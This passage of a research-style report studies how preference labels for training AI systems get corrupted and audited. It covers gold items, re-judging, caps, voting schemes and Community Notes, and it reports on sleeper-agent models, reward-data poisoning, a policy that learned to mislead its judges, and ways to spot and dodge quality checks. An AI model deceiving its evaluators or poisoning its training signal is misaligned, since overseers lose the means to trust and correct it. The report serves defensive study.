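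Conference organizers have adopted randomized reviewer assignment, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which uses the randomness to estimate how well other ways of assigning reviewers would work. Developers could similarly give each judge a random sample from the same pool of items. A judge who approved one company's products unusually often would then stand out, because the difference couldn't come from having been given different work.

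### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced return visits to check 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

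Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, but return visits found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so a better choice of auditors doesn't explain the result.

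This result can't be credited to random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and say they cannot separate the effects experimentally. They argue that return visits alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and that random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Reported pollution jumped in the plants under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

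The old system already had a form of rotation and a cap. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year. False reporting was common anyway, at least partly because plants chose their own auditors and could replace one lenient firm with another.

AI developers usually choose and pay their own judges, so they already have some of what the Gujarat trial introduced. They should therefore expect a smaller gain from random assignment than the trial's 80% reduction.

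### Forced changes of audit firm

Many countries require companies to change their financial auditors after a set number of years. Supporters say a new auditor takes a fresh look and has no friendships with the company's managers. Opponents say a new auditor knows less about the business than the old one and will miss errors while learning. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies and found them almost evenly divided.

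| Studies | Favourable to rotation | Unfavourable | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 43 | 41 | 33 | 11 |
| The 92 on audit quality | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 |

A count like this doesn't weigh the studies by quality. Many of the unfavourable ones come from the United States, which has never required companies to change audit firms. Researchers there often studied how long companies had kept the same auditor, but companies that change by choice may differ from those forced to change. Studies of countries with such a rule tend to be more favourable, though South Korea and Indonesia are exceptions. Both countries adopted the rule and later dropped it, and studies in both found that audit quality was lower under the rule and improved after it ended.

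Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, and its experience gives some idea of the drawbacks. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year. They charged 16% less at first, but later more than made up the discount by charging higher fees. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

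Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found that Italian auditors became more cautious in the last three years before they had to give up a client. This could be because auditors improve as they learn the client's business, but departing auditors may also take more care because a successor will soon examine their work. If the successor's review is the reason, a developer could get part of the benefit without replacing any judges, by telling them that a colleague will relabel some of their items.

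It may also matter where a replacement labeler comes from. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that European companies got a fresh look from a new audit firm, while standard practices within a firm may limit what a new partner can change. By analogy, a new labeler with the same training and instructions as the old one may bring little fresh perspective.

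### What rotation costs a labelling project

New labelers need training, and someone has to check their work. Wen and colleagues gave their judges warm-up examples and used error rates to verify their skills, while Stiennon and colleagues relied on detailed instructions and regular feedback. A project that keeps replacing labelers has to repeat this work. New labelers will probably be less consistent at first, which weakens the signal for the reward model much as randomly flipped labels do.

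Each replacement also gives an infiltrator another chance to enter. If 1% of applicants are infiltrators and screening misses them all, a pool of 70 has a 50% chance of including at least one. A project that replaces everyone each quarter hires 280 people a year, which raises the chance to 94%. The expected share of corrupt labels is still 1%, because each infiltrator stays for only a quarter of the year, which also limits what any one of them can do.

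Short stays also make a dishonest labeler harder to identify. Suppose honest labelers disagree with researchers on 23% of items, and a saboteur's deliberate errors raise this to 25%. Researchers would have to check about 1,800 of the saboteur's labels before the gap reached twice its standard error, and a labeler who leaves after 500 never produces that many. Even with 1,800 labels each, one or two honest people in a pool of 70 would look equally suspicious by chance.

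Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping the same pool and drawing the judge for each item at random. This makes it harder for an adversary to direct an item to a chosen judge, and preserves the judges' experience and records. Replacing the pool makes more sense when the developer suspects that an adversary has already corrupted much of it.

### Caps and decaying weights

Random assignment isn't possible when users choose what to report, as they do with spam. In these cases, Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's examples less weight as the number of reports grows. He applies the same principle to internet addresses, since one person may control many accounts.

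With a cap, the number of accounts an adversary needs is

accounts = labels needed / labels allowed per account

In the earlier Gmail example, a spammer needed 3,000 false "not spam" labels to outvote 2,000 honest reports. Without a cap, three accounts could supply them by filing 1,000 each. With a cap of ten labels per account, the spammer would need 300 accounts, and with a cap of one, 3,000. But the spammer already had 3,000 accounts and used each once, so even a cap of one would have made no difference.

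Decaying weights have a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. Bursztein gives no formula, but suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. Then 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5, and a spammer who files 1,000 reports from each account would need about 400 accounts instead of three. The decay takes just as much influence from an honest user who carefully reports 1,000 spam messages, and who may be one of the filter's best sources of labels.

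Both measures rely on accounts being hard to get, but accounts are cheap. Bursztein warns that limiting how often each account or address can test a filter encourages attackers to create fake accounts and take over other people's computers. He sees the widespread use of such limits as a major reason for the black markets in accounts and addresses. Capping each labeler's share gives attackers the same incentive to get more accounts.

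Caps should work better in a paid pool, where the developer can check who each judge is. They would still have to be very tight to stop the most efficient attacks. Wu and colleagues' attack on a chatbot's reward model needed only 0.3% of the labels, and capping each judge at that share would take at least 334 judges. A looser cap could help if comparisons were assigned at random, because a corrupt judge would then be unlikely to receive many of the ones such an attack depends on.

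## Auditing judges with planted deceptions

Random assignment and caps limit the damage a bad judge can do, but they don't identify the bad judges. Auditing compares judgements with answers the developer has more reason to trust, to try to find the bad labels or the judges who gave them.

Developers can run these audits in several ways, each testing something different. They can mix gold items, whose correct answers are known, in with ordinary ones to see whether a judge answers correctly. In re-judging, better-informed people judge a random sample of the labeled items again, much as engineers in Gujarat revisited plants to check the auditors' readings. Developers can also hire people, or train a model, to produce deceptive items and see which judges accept them. A fixed gold dataset tests the trained model instead of the judges, usually just before release.

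### How many labels to recheck

Suppose a share b of the labels is bad, and an auditor who rechecks a bad label recognizes it with probability d. The chance that n random rechecks turn up at least one bad label is

1 − (1 − b·d)^n

An auditor who rechecks n random labels has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad label when n is about 3/(b·d), where b is the share of labels that are bad and d is the chance that the auditor recognizes a bad one. If 0.3% of labels are bad, as in Wu and colleagues' attack on a chatbot's reward model, an auditor who recognizes every bad label must recheck about 1,000 labels, and one who recognizes half of them must recheck about 2,000. An auditor who is fooled by the same deceptions as the judges has a d of zero and finds none, even after rechecking the whole dataset.

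For deceptive outputs, d may be low. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, judges accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers. A second judge from the same pool, given the same three minutes, would therefore catch about 35%, and the audit would need about 2,900 rechecks. Even that is probably too few, because every wrongly approved answer has already fooled one judge and is likely to be one of the more convincing ones.

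Finding one bad label is also a modest goal. In a dataset of 30,000 comparisons with 90 bad labels, rechecking 1,000 would cover about three of them and leave the other 87 in place. Those three would be hard to pick out. Labelers in the summarization project disagreed with researchers 23% of the time, and at that rate the auditor would have to notice that three of about 230 disagreements favour the same company.

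If a perfect auditor rechecks 1,000 labels and finds nothing wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are bad. If the auditor catches only half of bad labels, the limit is 0.6%. The developer can't calculate this limit without knowing what share of bad labels the auditor catches. The developer can estimate that share by planting known deceptions in the auditor's sample and counting how many the auditor catches, but the estimate is reliable only if the planted deceptions are as hard to spot as real ones. If 0.3% of labels were bad and an auditor caught 90% of planted deceptions but 10% of real ones, the developer would believe that 1,100 rechecks gave a 95% chance of finding a bad label, when the true chance was 28%.

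### Checking suspicious items first

An auditor can save a lot of work by starting with labels that look suspicious. If a screening method flags 5% of the dataset and that 5% contains half of the bad labels, then 3% of the flagged labels are bad, compared with 0.3% of the whole dataset. A perfect auditor needs only about 100 rechecks of flagged labels for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Rechecking all 1,500 flagged labels would find 45 of the 90 bad labels, whereas 1,500 random rechecks would find four or five.

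The saving disappears if the adversary knows what the method looks for and avoids it, so it makes sense to reserve some rechecks for random labels. A perfect auditor who uses 500 of 1,000 rechecks this way still has a 78% chance of finding a bad label, whatever the adversary knows about the screening.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) screened about 102,000 comparisons by examining a reward model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They picked 32 features related to safety, then scored each comparison by how much more strongly the winning answer showed the safe features than the losing answer did. In the lowest-scoring comparisons, the label seemed to favour the less safe answer.

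When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retrained a small reward model, its score on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3 to 94.2. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0, so most of the gain came from choosing the right comparisons. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% helped less, probably because it also discarded unusual but correct labels. An auditor who rechecked the flagged comparisons could keep those. But the method relies on a reward model trained on the same labels to assess safety, so it may miss a mistake that is consistent across them.

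### What audits of preference data have measured

Recent estimates of error in public preference datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five of these datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
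| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |

A program flagged these labels as possible errors, and no one confirmed them. If 47.8% of the SHP labels were really wrong, they would be little more accurate than coin flips. It seems more likely that many of the flagged labels record preferences that are hard for a model to predict.

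Another method gives a different figure for the same data. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and then counting the labels it contradicts. The reward model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. So the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, though only slightly more for TL;DR.

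*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent judges instead of improbable labels. Dropping the most inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, which random inconsistency alone would not explain. The verdicts evidently depend heavily on which judges the developer keeps, but this doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

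All of these methods detect inconsistent labels, but a deception that almost always works produces consistent ones. If nearly every judge approves programs that pass simple tests, a model trained on those labels will predict the approvals and flag none of them. A dataset with a 1.4% flag rate could therefore contain more successful deceptions than one with a 39% flag rate.

Checking by hand can also find consistent errors, including errors in the answers that developers treat as correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a test set of database-query problems that an outside company, Arcwise, had reviewed. Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 items (32.3%), and two of the paper's authors inspected the corrections and agreed with them. Right answers are much better defined for database queries than for comparisons of chatbot answers. If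 a third of a gold set's answers were wrong, a perfect judge would score 67% and could be rejected.

### Judges who recognize the gold items

Gold items need clear answers, or the developer would penalize honest disagreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) therefore proposes choosing comparisons whose correct preference is highly certain. Such items work well for catching judges who click at random, but they are less useful for testing whether a careful judge would see through a convincing wrong answer, because people's preferences are least reliable on comparisons that contain one.

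They also provide little evidence about a saboteur who lies on only a few items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who gives 400 labels would see 20 gold items. If the saboteur lies only about a brand that appears in 5% of comparisons, roughly one of those 20 will mention it, and a single wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

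Workers who share information can do better than that by finding out which items are gold. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) points out that they can compare their tasks to find the ones they have in common. Checco, Bates and Demartini designed a browser plug-in to do this automatically (*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, 2020). It converts each task into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each code appears. Gold items appear often because they are expensive to write, so there are few of them and each goes to many workers.

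Their example is a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold ones, run with a crowdsourcing platform's default settings. Three workers label each ordinary item. Every worker also answers ten gold items in an opening quiz and one more on each page of ten. Even if every worker finished the maximum of nine pages, the average gold item would appear about 14 times. The plug-in can identify gold items by how often they recur, without having any of the answers.

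Checco and colleagues replayed the records of a real job in which 336 workers classified political sentences, to simulate what would have happened if everyone had used the plug-in and ignored unmarked items. When there were few gold items or few judgements per item, workers could finish in about a fifth of the time once the server had enough data. They answered about two questions in ten, yet their average score stayed above the 70% pass mark. On a larger job, they had to answer about half the questions. The time saved depended on how many workers used the plug-in, and would have been negligible if only 10% had.

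Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 workers, some saw a plug-in that correctly marked every gold item. These workers spent longer on the marked items but did not neglect the others, and average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. They knew the plug-in came from the person who had set the job, which may have discouraged cheating. The study shows that workers could identify gold items and skip the rest, but it does not show that workers actually do this.

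A saboteur who knows which items are gold can answer those correctly and lie on the others, and the developer will see a perfect record. The saboteur has a stronger reason to use this information than a worker who just wants to finish early.

Defending the gold items is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of labelling. Always sending out the gold item that workers had seen least made no significant difference. Writing a new gold item each time would be ideal if the items differed enough, but this takes careful design. Re-judging a sample of finished labels avoids the problem, because the developer can choose the sample after the judges have answered, and judges can't recognize in advance which items will be checked.

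### Rare targets in airports and breast screening

People miss more targets when targets are rare. This affects auditors who look for a few bad labels among thousands, just as it affects people who screen baggage or mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, which is close to the 0.3% in the sampling example.

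This effect increases the number of rechecks an audit needs. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of bad labels in training, where half the labels are bad, but 40% in a real audit. The auditor then needs about 1,700 rechecks instead of 1,100. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in auditors of preference labels, who read text rather than search pictures.

Planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes when only 10% of displays contained one. Adding displays with a known T, and telling the students afterwards whether they had found it, helped them detect the real ones without noticeably raising false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent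 targets also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for either a T or an O, the more often a letter was planted, the more its detection improved. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes that shared features with the frequently planted letter, but did not inspect more of the display. If this carries over to labelling, planting answers with invented quotations would make judges more alert to invented quotations but might not help them much in judging tangled programs.

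Many countries require airports to project images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags, partly to test the staff. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

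Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. They may have caught some because the images looked fake, so the figure could overstate how well they would detect a real weapon. The same could happen with planted chatbot answers if the people who write them have a recognizable style.

Planted targets may also not be the best use of an inspector's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

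### A detector that passed the wrong test

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty with detectors. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to catch a "sleeper agent". Researchers had trained this model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe needed only two examples, one in which an assistant says yes when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it says no. Subtracting the internal activity for one answer from that for the other gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's activity points in that direction.

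The probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues then tried a similar probe on the programs from their own experiment, where the model had learned to mislead judges through ordinary training on a reward. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result, which was "not much better than random guessing".

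One possible reason is that the trigger switched the sleeper agent between two distinct modes, while Wen and colleagues' model may have written wrong programs in much the same way as right ones. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only one kind of probe on one model. Still, a developer who relied on the 99.3% figure would have had almost no protection.

A better test would use deceptions that training produced. Developers can take tasks with known answers, collect the wrong outputs that score highest after training, and check whether auditors reject them. Wen and colleagues' wrong programs are examples of such outputs. But this test can't cover tasks where developers have no way to establish the right answer, and judges may be fooled in other ways on those tasks.

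### Searching for answers that reward models overrate

Instead of waiting for a policy to find a reward model's mistakes, a developer can train another model to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second opinion R₂. The attacking model earns

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

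for an answer y to prompt x, provided that R₁ scores it above the average answer from the original chatbot. Otherwise it earns a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly dislikes.

An attack on three leading reward models succeeded in 100% of cases against a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. Four people checked a sample of the results. The answers were obviously bad. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

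To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and retrained it from scratch on the original data plus the new pairs. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

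Adv-RM is much less suited to finding errors that judges share, because both reward models will have learned them. Suppose an answer fools the judges and scores 2 with each model. At λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 2 − 20 = −18. An answer full of gibberish that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets 1 + 20 = 21. The search therefore moves away from answers that fool people. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

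The repair step has the same limitation. Bukharin and colleagues could label the attacking answers as worse without asking anyone, because those answers were nearly always bad. If the search found a convincing deception, asking the usual judges to label it would only confirm the reward model's mistake. By the first section's test, Adv-RM repairs faults that would disappear if the reward model copied its judges perfectly.

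A second reward model, trained on labels from better-informed judges, might extend the method. The attacker would then be rewarded for answers that impress ordinary judges but not better-informed ones. This would require enough labels from better-informed judges to train a reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues did not try this extension.

### Testing each new model before release

Bursztein recommends building a "golden dataset" that every new abuse classifier must predict accurately before it goes into production. It should contain known attacks and normal content representative of what the system handles. If spammers have managed to shift the filter by reporting their own mail as "not spam", the new classifier should do worse on the known spam. The developer can then hold it back before users notice anything, without having to identify any of the false reports.

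Testing a reward model on a gold dataset works only if the dataset covers what the adversary changed. In an attack that Shi and colleagues simulated, flipping 0.5% of labels, chosen with the same safety features, cut a reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Its score for ordinary chat barely moved, from 89.4 to 89.1, so a gold dataset of ordinary conversations would have missed the attack. If 5% of the items had concerned safety, the overall score would have dropped by less than one point, so developers need to look at each category separately. Even a good safety test would miss Sanderson and colleagues' attack unless the test happened to include the trigger phrase.

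The fixed answers also have to come from someone who wasn't fooled. This is fairly easy for known spam, where an analyst can follow the links and see what the sender was selling. For chatbot answers, a developer might save money by taking the fixed answers from the usual judges. A reward model that had learned to prefer the deceptions that fool those judges would then pass, and one that had learned to reject them would lose points.

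## Combining many judges

A developer who can't tell which judges are wrong can ask several of them about each item and combine their verdicts. This removes most errors when judges make separate mistakes, but it adds errors when an item fools most of them.

### When a majority does worse than one judge

Suppose five judges vote on whether an answer is right, and each has the same chance p of voting correctly, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are correct is

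10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 35% of the time on a deceptive answer, a majority of five is right 24% of the time and a majority of 25 only 6%. In one setting, Wen and colleagues' judges were each right about 35% of the time on the trained model's wrong answers.

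Majority voting can therefore increase the reward advantage of deceptive outputs. In the earlier worked example, judges preferred a deceptive output 60% of the time. If five such judges compare each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the deceptive output wins 68% of comparisons. Its reward advantage grows from 0.405 to 0.77, and its share of outputs after training at β = 0.1 rises from 37% to 96%. Recording the five votes as separate labels avoids this, because the overall preference stays at 60%.

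A stricter rule doesn't help much either. Suppose judges approve 70% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If all five must approve an answer, the share of wrong answers accepted falls to 12%, but the share of right answers accepted also falls, to 17%.

The idea that larger groups judge better goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the theorem assumes equally competent judges, independent votes and a single dimension of truth, and that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

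Judges' votes are not independent if the judges tend to fail on the same items. Suppose judges get 90% of ordinary items right but only 35% of deceptive ones, and 36% of items are deceptive. Each judge is right about 70% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 72% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their votes were independent. A very large crowd would get nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every deceptive item wrong, so its majority would be right about 64% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

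### Weighting judges by their record

Some judges are better than others, and a developer can often tell which without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers and estimates how often each judge gives each verdict when the provisional answer is "right" and when it is "wrong". It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

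In the simplest case, with two equally common answers and judges who are equally accurate on both, the weight of a judge with accuracy p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five judges like the second. A saboteur who is right only 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.4, so their votes are still useful as evidence for the opposite answer.

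This works only if honest judges are in the majority. Reversing every answer and every judge's estimated accuracy would fit the votes equally well, and the method picks one version over the other only because it starts from the majority verdict. The basic method also keeps each judge's weight the same across all items, so judges who do well on ordinary items keep their high weights on the deceptive ones that fool them. An expert who sees through the deception loses a little weight for disagreeing with the consensus on those items.

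Goyal and colleagues note that a method using consistency as a sign of quality can rate partisans as reliable because their votes are highly predictable.

### How Community Notes separates approval from political agreement

X's Community Notes system tries to allow for partisanship. Contributors write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm models the rating that person u gives note n as

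rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's leaning is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, meaning the approval that the raters' generosity and leanings don't explain. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics. To appear publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a leaning between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

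For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' leanings on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's leaning, and the height of the line at a leaning of zero gives the score, after subtracting μ and i_u. Suppose those two terms add up to 0.3 for everyone. A note gets 100 ratings, 90 from people with a leaning of +0.5 who all find it helpful and 10 from people at −0.5 who all don't. The line passes through 0.5 in the middle, so the score is 0.2 and the note stays hidden. Another note also gets 90% approval, but from both groups equally. Its line is flat at 0.9, its score is 0.6, and it can appear. (This leaves out the penalties that the algorithm uses to keep its estimates small.)

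The penalty on scores is five times as large as the one on leanings, so the algorithm attributes approval to political agreement where it can. The penalty on scores also makes publication depend on the number of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no unexplained approval. A note with nine ratings therefore needs average unexplained approval of 0.80 to reach the threshold, while a note with 90 needs only 0.44. This makes it harder for a few accounts to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate.

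Looking for agreement across political sides corrects partisan errors. It doesn't protect against a note that misleads both sides equally, because the algorithm would count their shared mistake as evidence of quality.

After adjusting for raters' leanings, the algorithm gives every rater the same influence on the score. Goyal and colleagues propose replacing i_n with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the estimated quality of notes. They tested this on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, after corrupting some of the raters. A third of the corrupted raters voted by ideology, a third at random, and a third always voted "helpful". With 1,000 corrupted raters, the average weight was 0.48 for corrupted raters and 1.00 for honest ones. The method still separated the two groups well with 100,000 corrupted raters, who made up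 more than half of the active raters in the test. The corrupted raters weren't all pushing in the same direction, which makes this result less surprising.

Coordinated attackers were harder to stop. In another test, groups of 10 to 80 raters with established records all voted against good notes from the other side. The new weights reduced the mean squared change in those notes' scores by 8% to 39%. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly to build influence and then use it against a few targets, and that a large enough group can shift the quality estimates the method measures everyone against.

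### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of the notes on X or the intentions of the people rating them, so researchers can't directly measure how often bad raters succeed. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulated data instead. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known helpfulness, generosity and leanings. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings, matching the real mix of verdicts and spread of ratings across people and notes, and ran X's open-source algorithm on them.

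In a small test where every rater judged every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistically sparse ratings, it usually left more than 40% of them unpublished, even though every rater was honest.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes normally but reversed their verdicts on helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters did not coordinate; each voted against any note that seemed good enough to be published.

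Coordinated raters who voted only against helpful notes with a particular leaning needed to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected. Fewer attackers were enough when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side. Depending on how these two conditions were combined, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

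X's algorithm tries to filter out bad raters by discarding anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts on notes less than two thirds of the time. This worked in the simulation while bad raters were fairly rare, but above about 12% they changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer caught them. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar weakness, since it also measures judges against a consensus they help create. A more selective attacker may not need to change the consensus. Someone who lies about one note in ten and otherwise agrees with everyone will match the verdicts 90% of the time, well above the two-thirds cutoff.

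The simulation made the algorithm's task easier by having raters differ along a single dimension, as the algorithm assumes, when real disagreements have many. It may also exaggerate the danger in other ways, since twelve percent of the 1.15 million people in X's data would be about 138,000 accounts, which would be hard to hide. But the simulation scattered bad raters at random, whereas real attackers can choose which notes to rate, so their share of the ratings on a particular note matters more than their share of the whole population.

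### Evidence from the real system

X's own data suggest that far fewer accounts can be enough when they concentrate on particular notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied accounts that build up rating histories suggesting different political views and then all support the same note. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and they ran every test offline. Among recent notes with scores in the lower half, fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold. This didn't work on any notes that the system had already scored as clearly unhelpful. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all for phone plans to verify the accounts.

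These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. After the study, X added a check that uses the same principle as drawing labelers at random. The system asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and calculates a second score from only those ratings. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't appear. If the system samples 1% of contributors, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, which raises the cost of an attack to around $3,000.

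The sampling check, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only block a note, so it doesn't help against Truong's attackers, who want good notes to stay hidden. Detecting accounts that vote together could help, because X can then drop their ratings.

Suppressing notes appears to be easier than promoting them. When Laprevotte replayed X's public data, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. Laprevotte proposes a rule that would also publish a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. With this rule, one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could get 17.7% of theirs published.

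There is also direct evidence that people try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that Telegram users organized to push notes already displayed on X back into the "Needs More Ratings" category, where the public can't see them.

It is much harder to say how often such efforts succeed. X publishes only about one note in ten, but many of the others lack ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on their score, and found that a third of them would pass with enough further ratings like those they already had. Many others probably remain unpublished because raters honestly disagree.

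The system has clearly not reached the total breakdown that Truong and colleagues simulated, in which every published note is unhelpful. When X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate published notes, about 91% of their helpful-or-not ratings are "helpful", according to Laprevotte's analysis. Laprevotte also cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Both figures cover only published notes, so they don't measure how many good notes attackers kept out.

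Results for X may not hold elsewhere. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says that the company started with X's algorithm but now calculates separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warned that the system assumes independent contributors who act in good faith. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation policies, advised the company not to expand the program to countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data showed that its safeguards worked. It also doubted that a single measure of polarization could describe societies divided by religion, language and ethnicity at once.

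### Training a writer on the crowd's ratings

So far, a successful attack on Community Notes changes which notes people see. If developers train a language model on the ratings, an attack could also change which notes the model writes.

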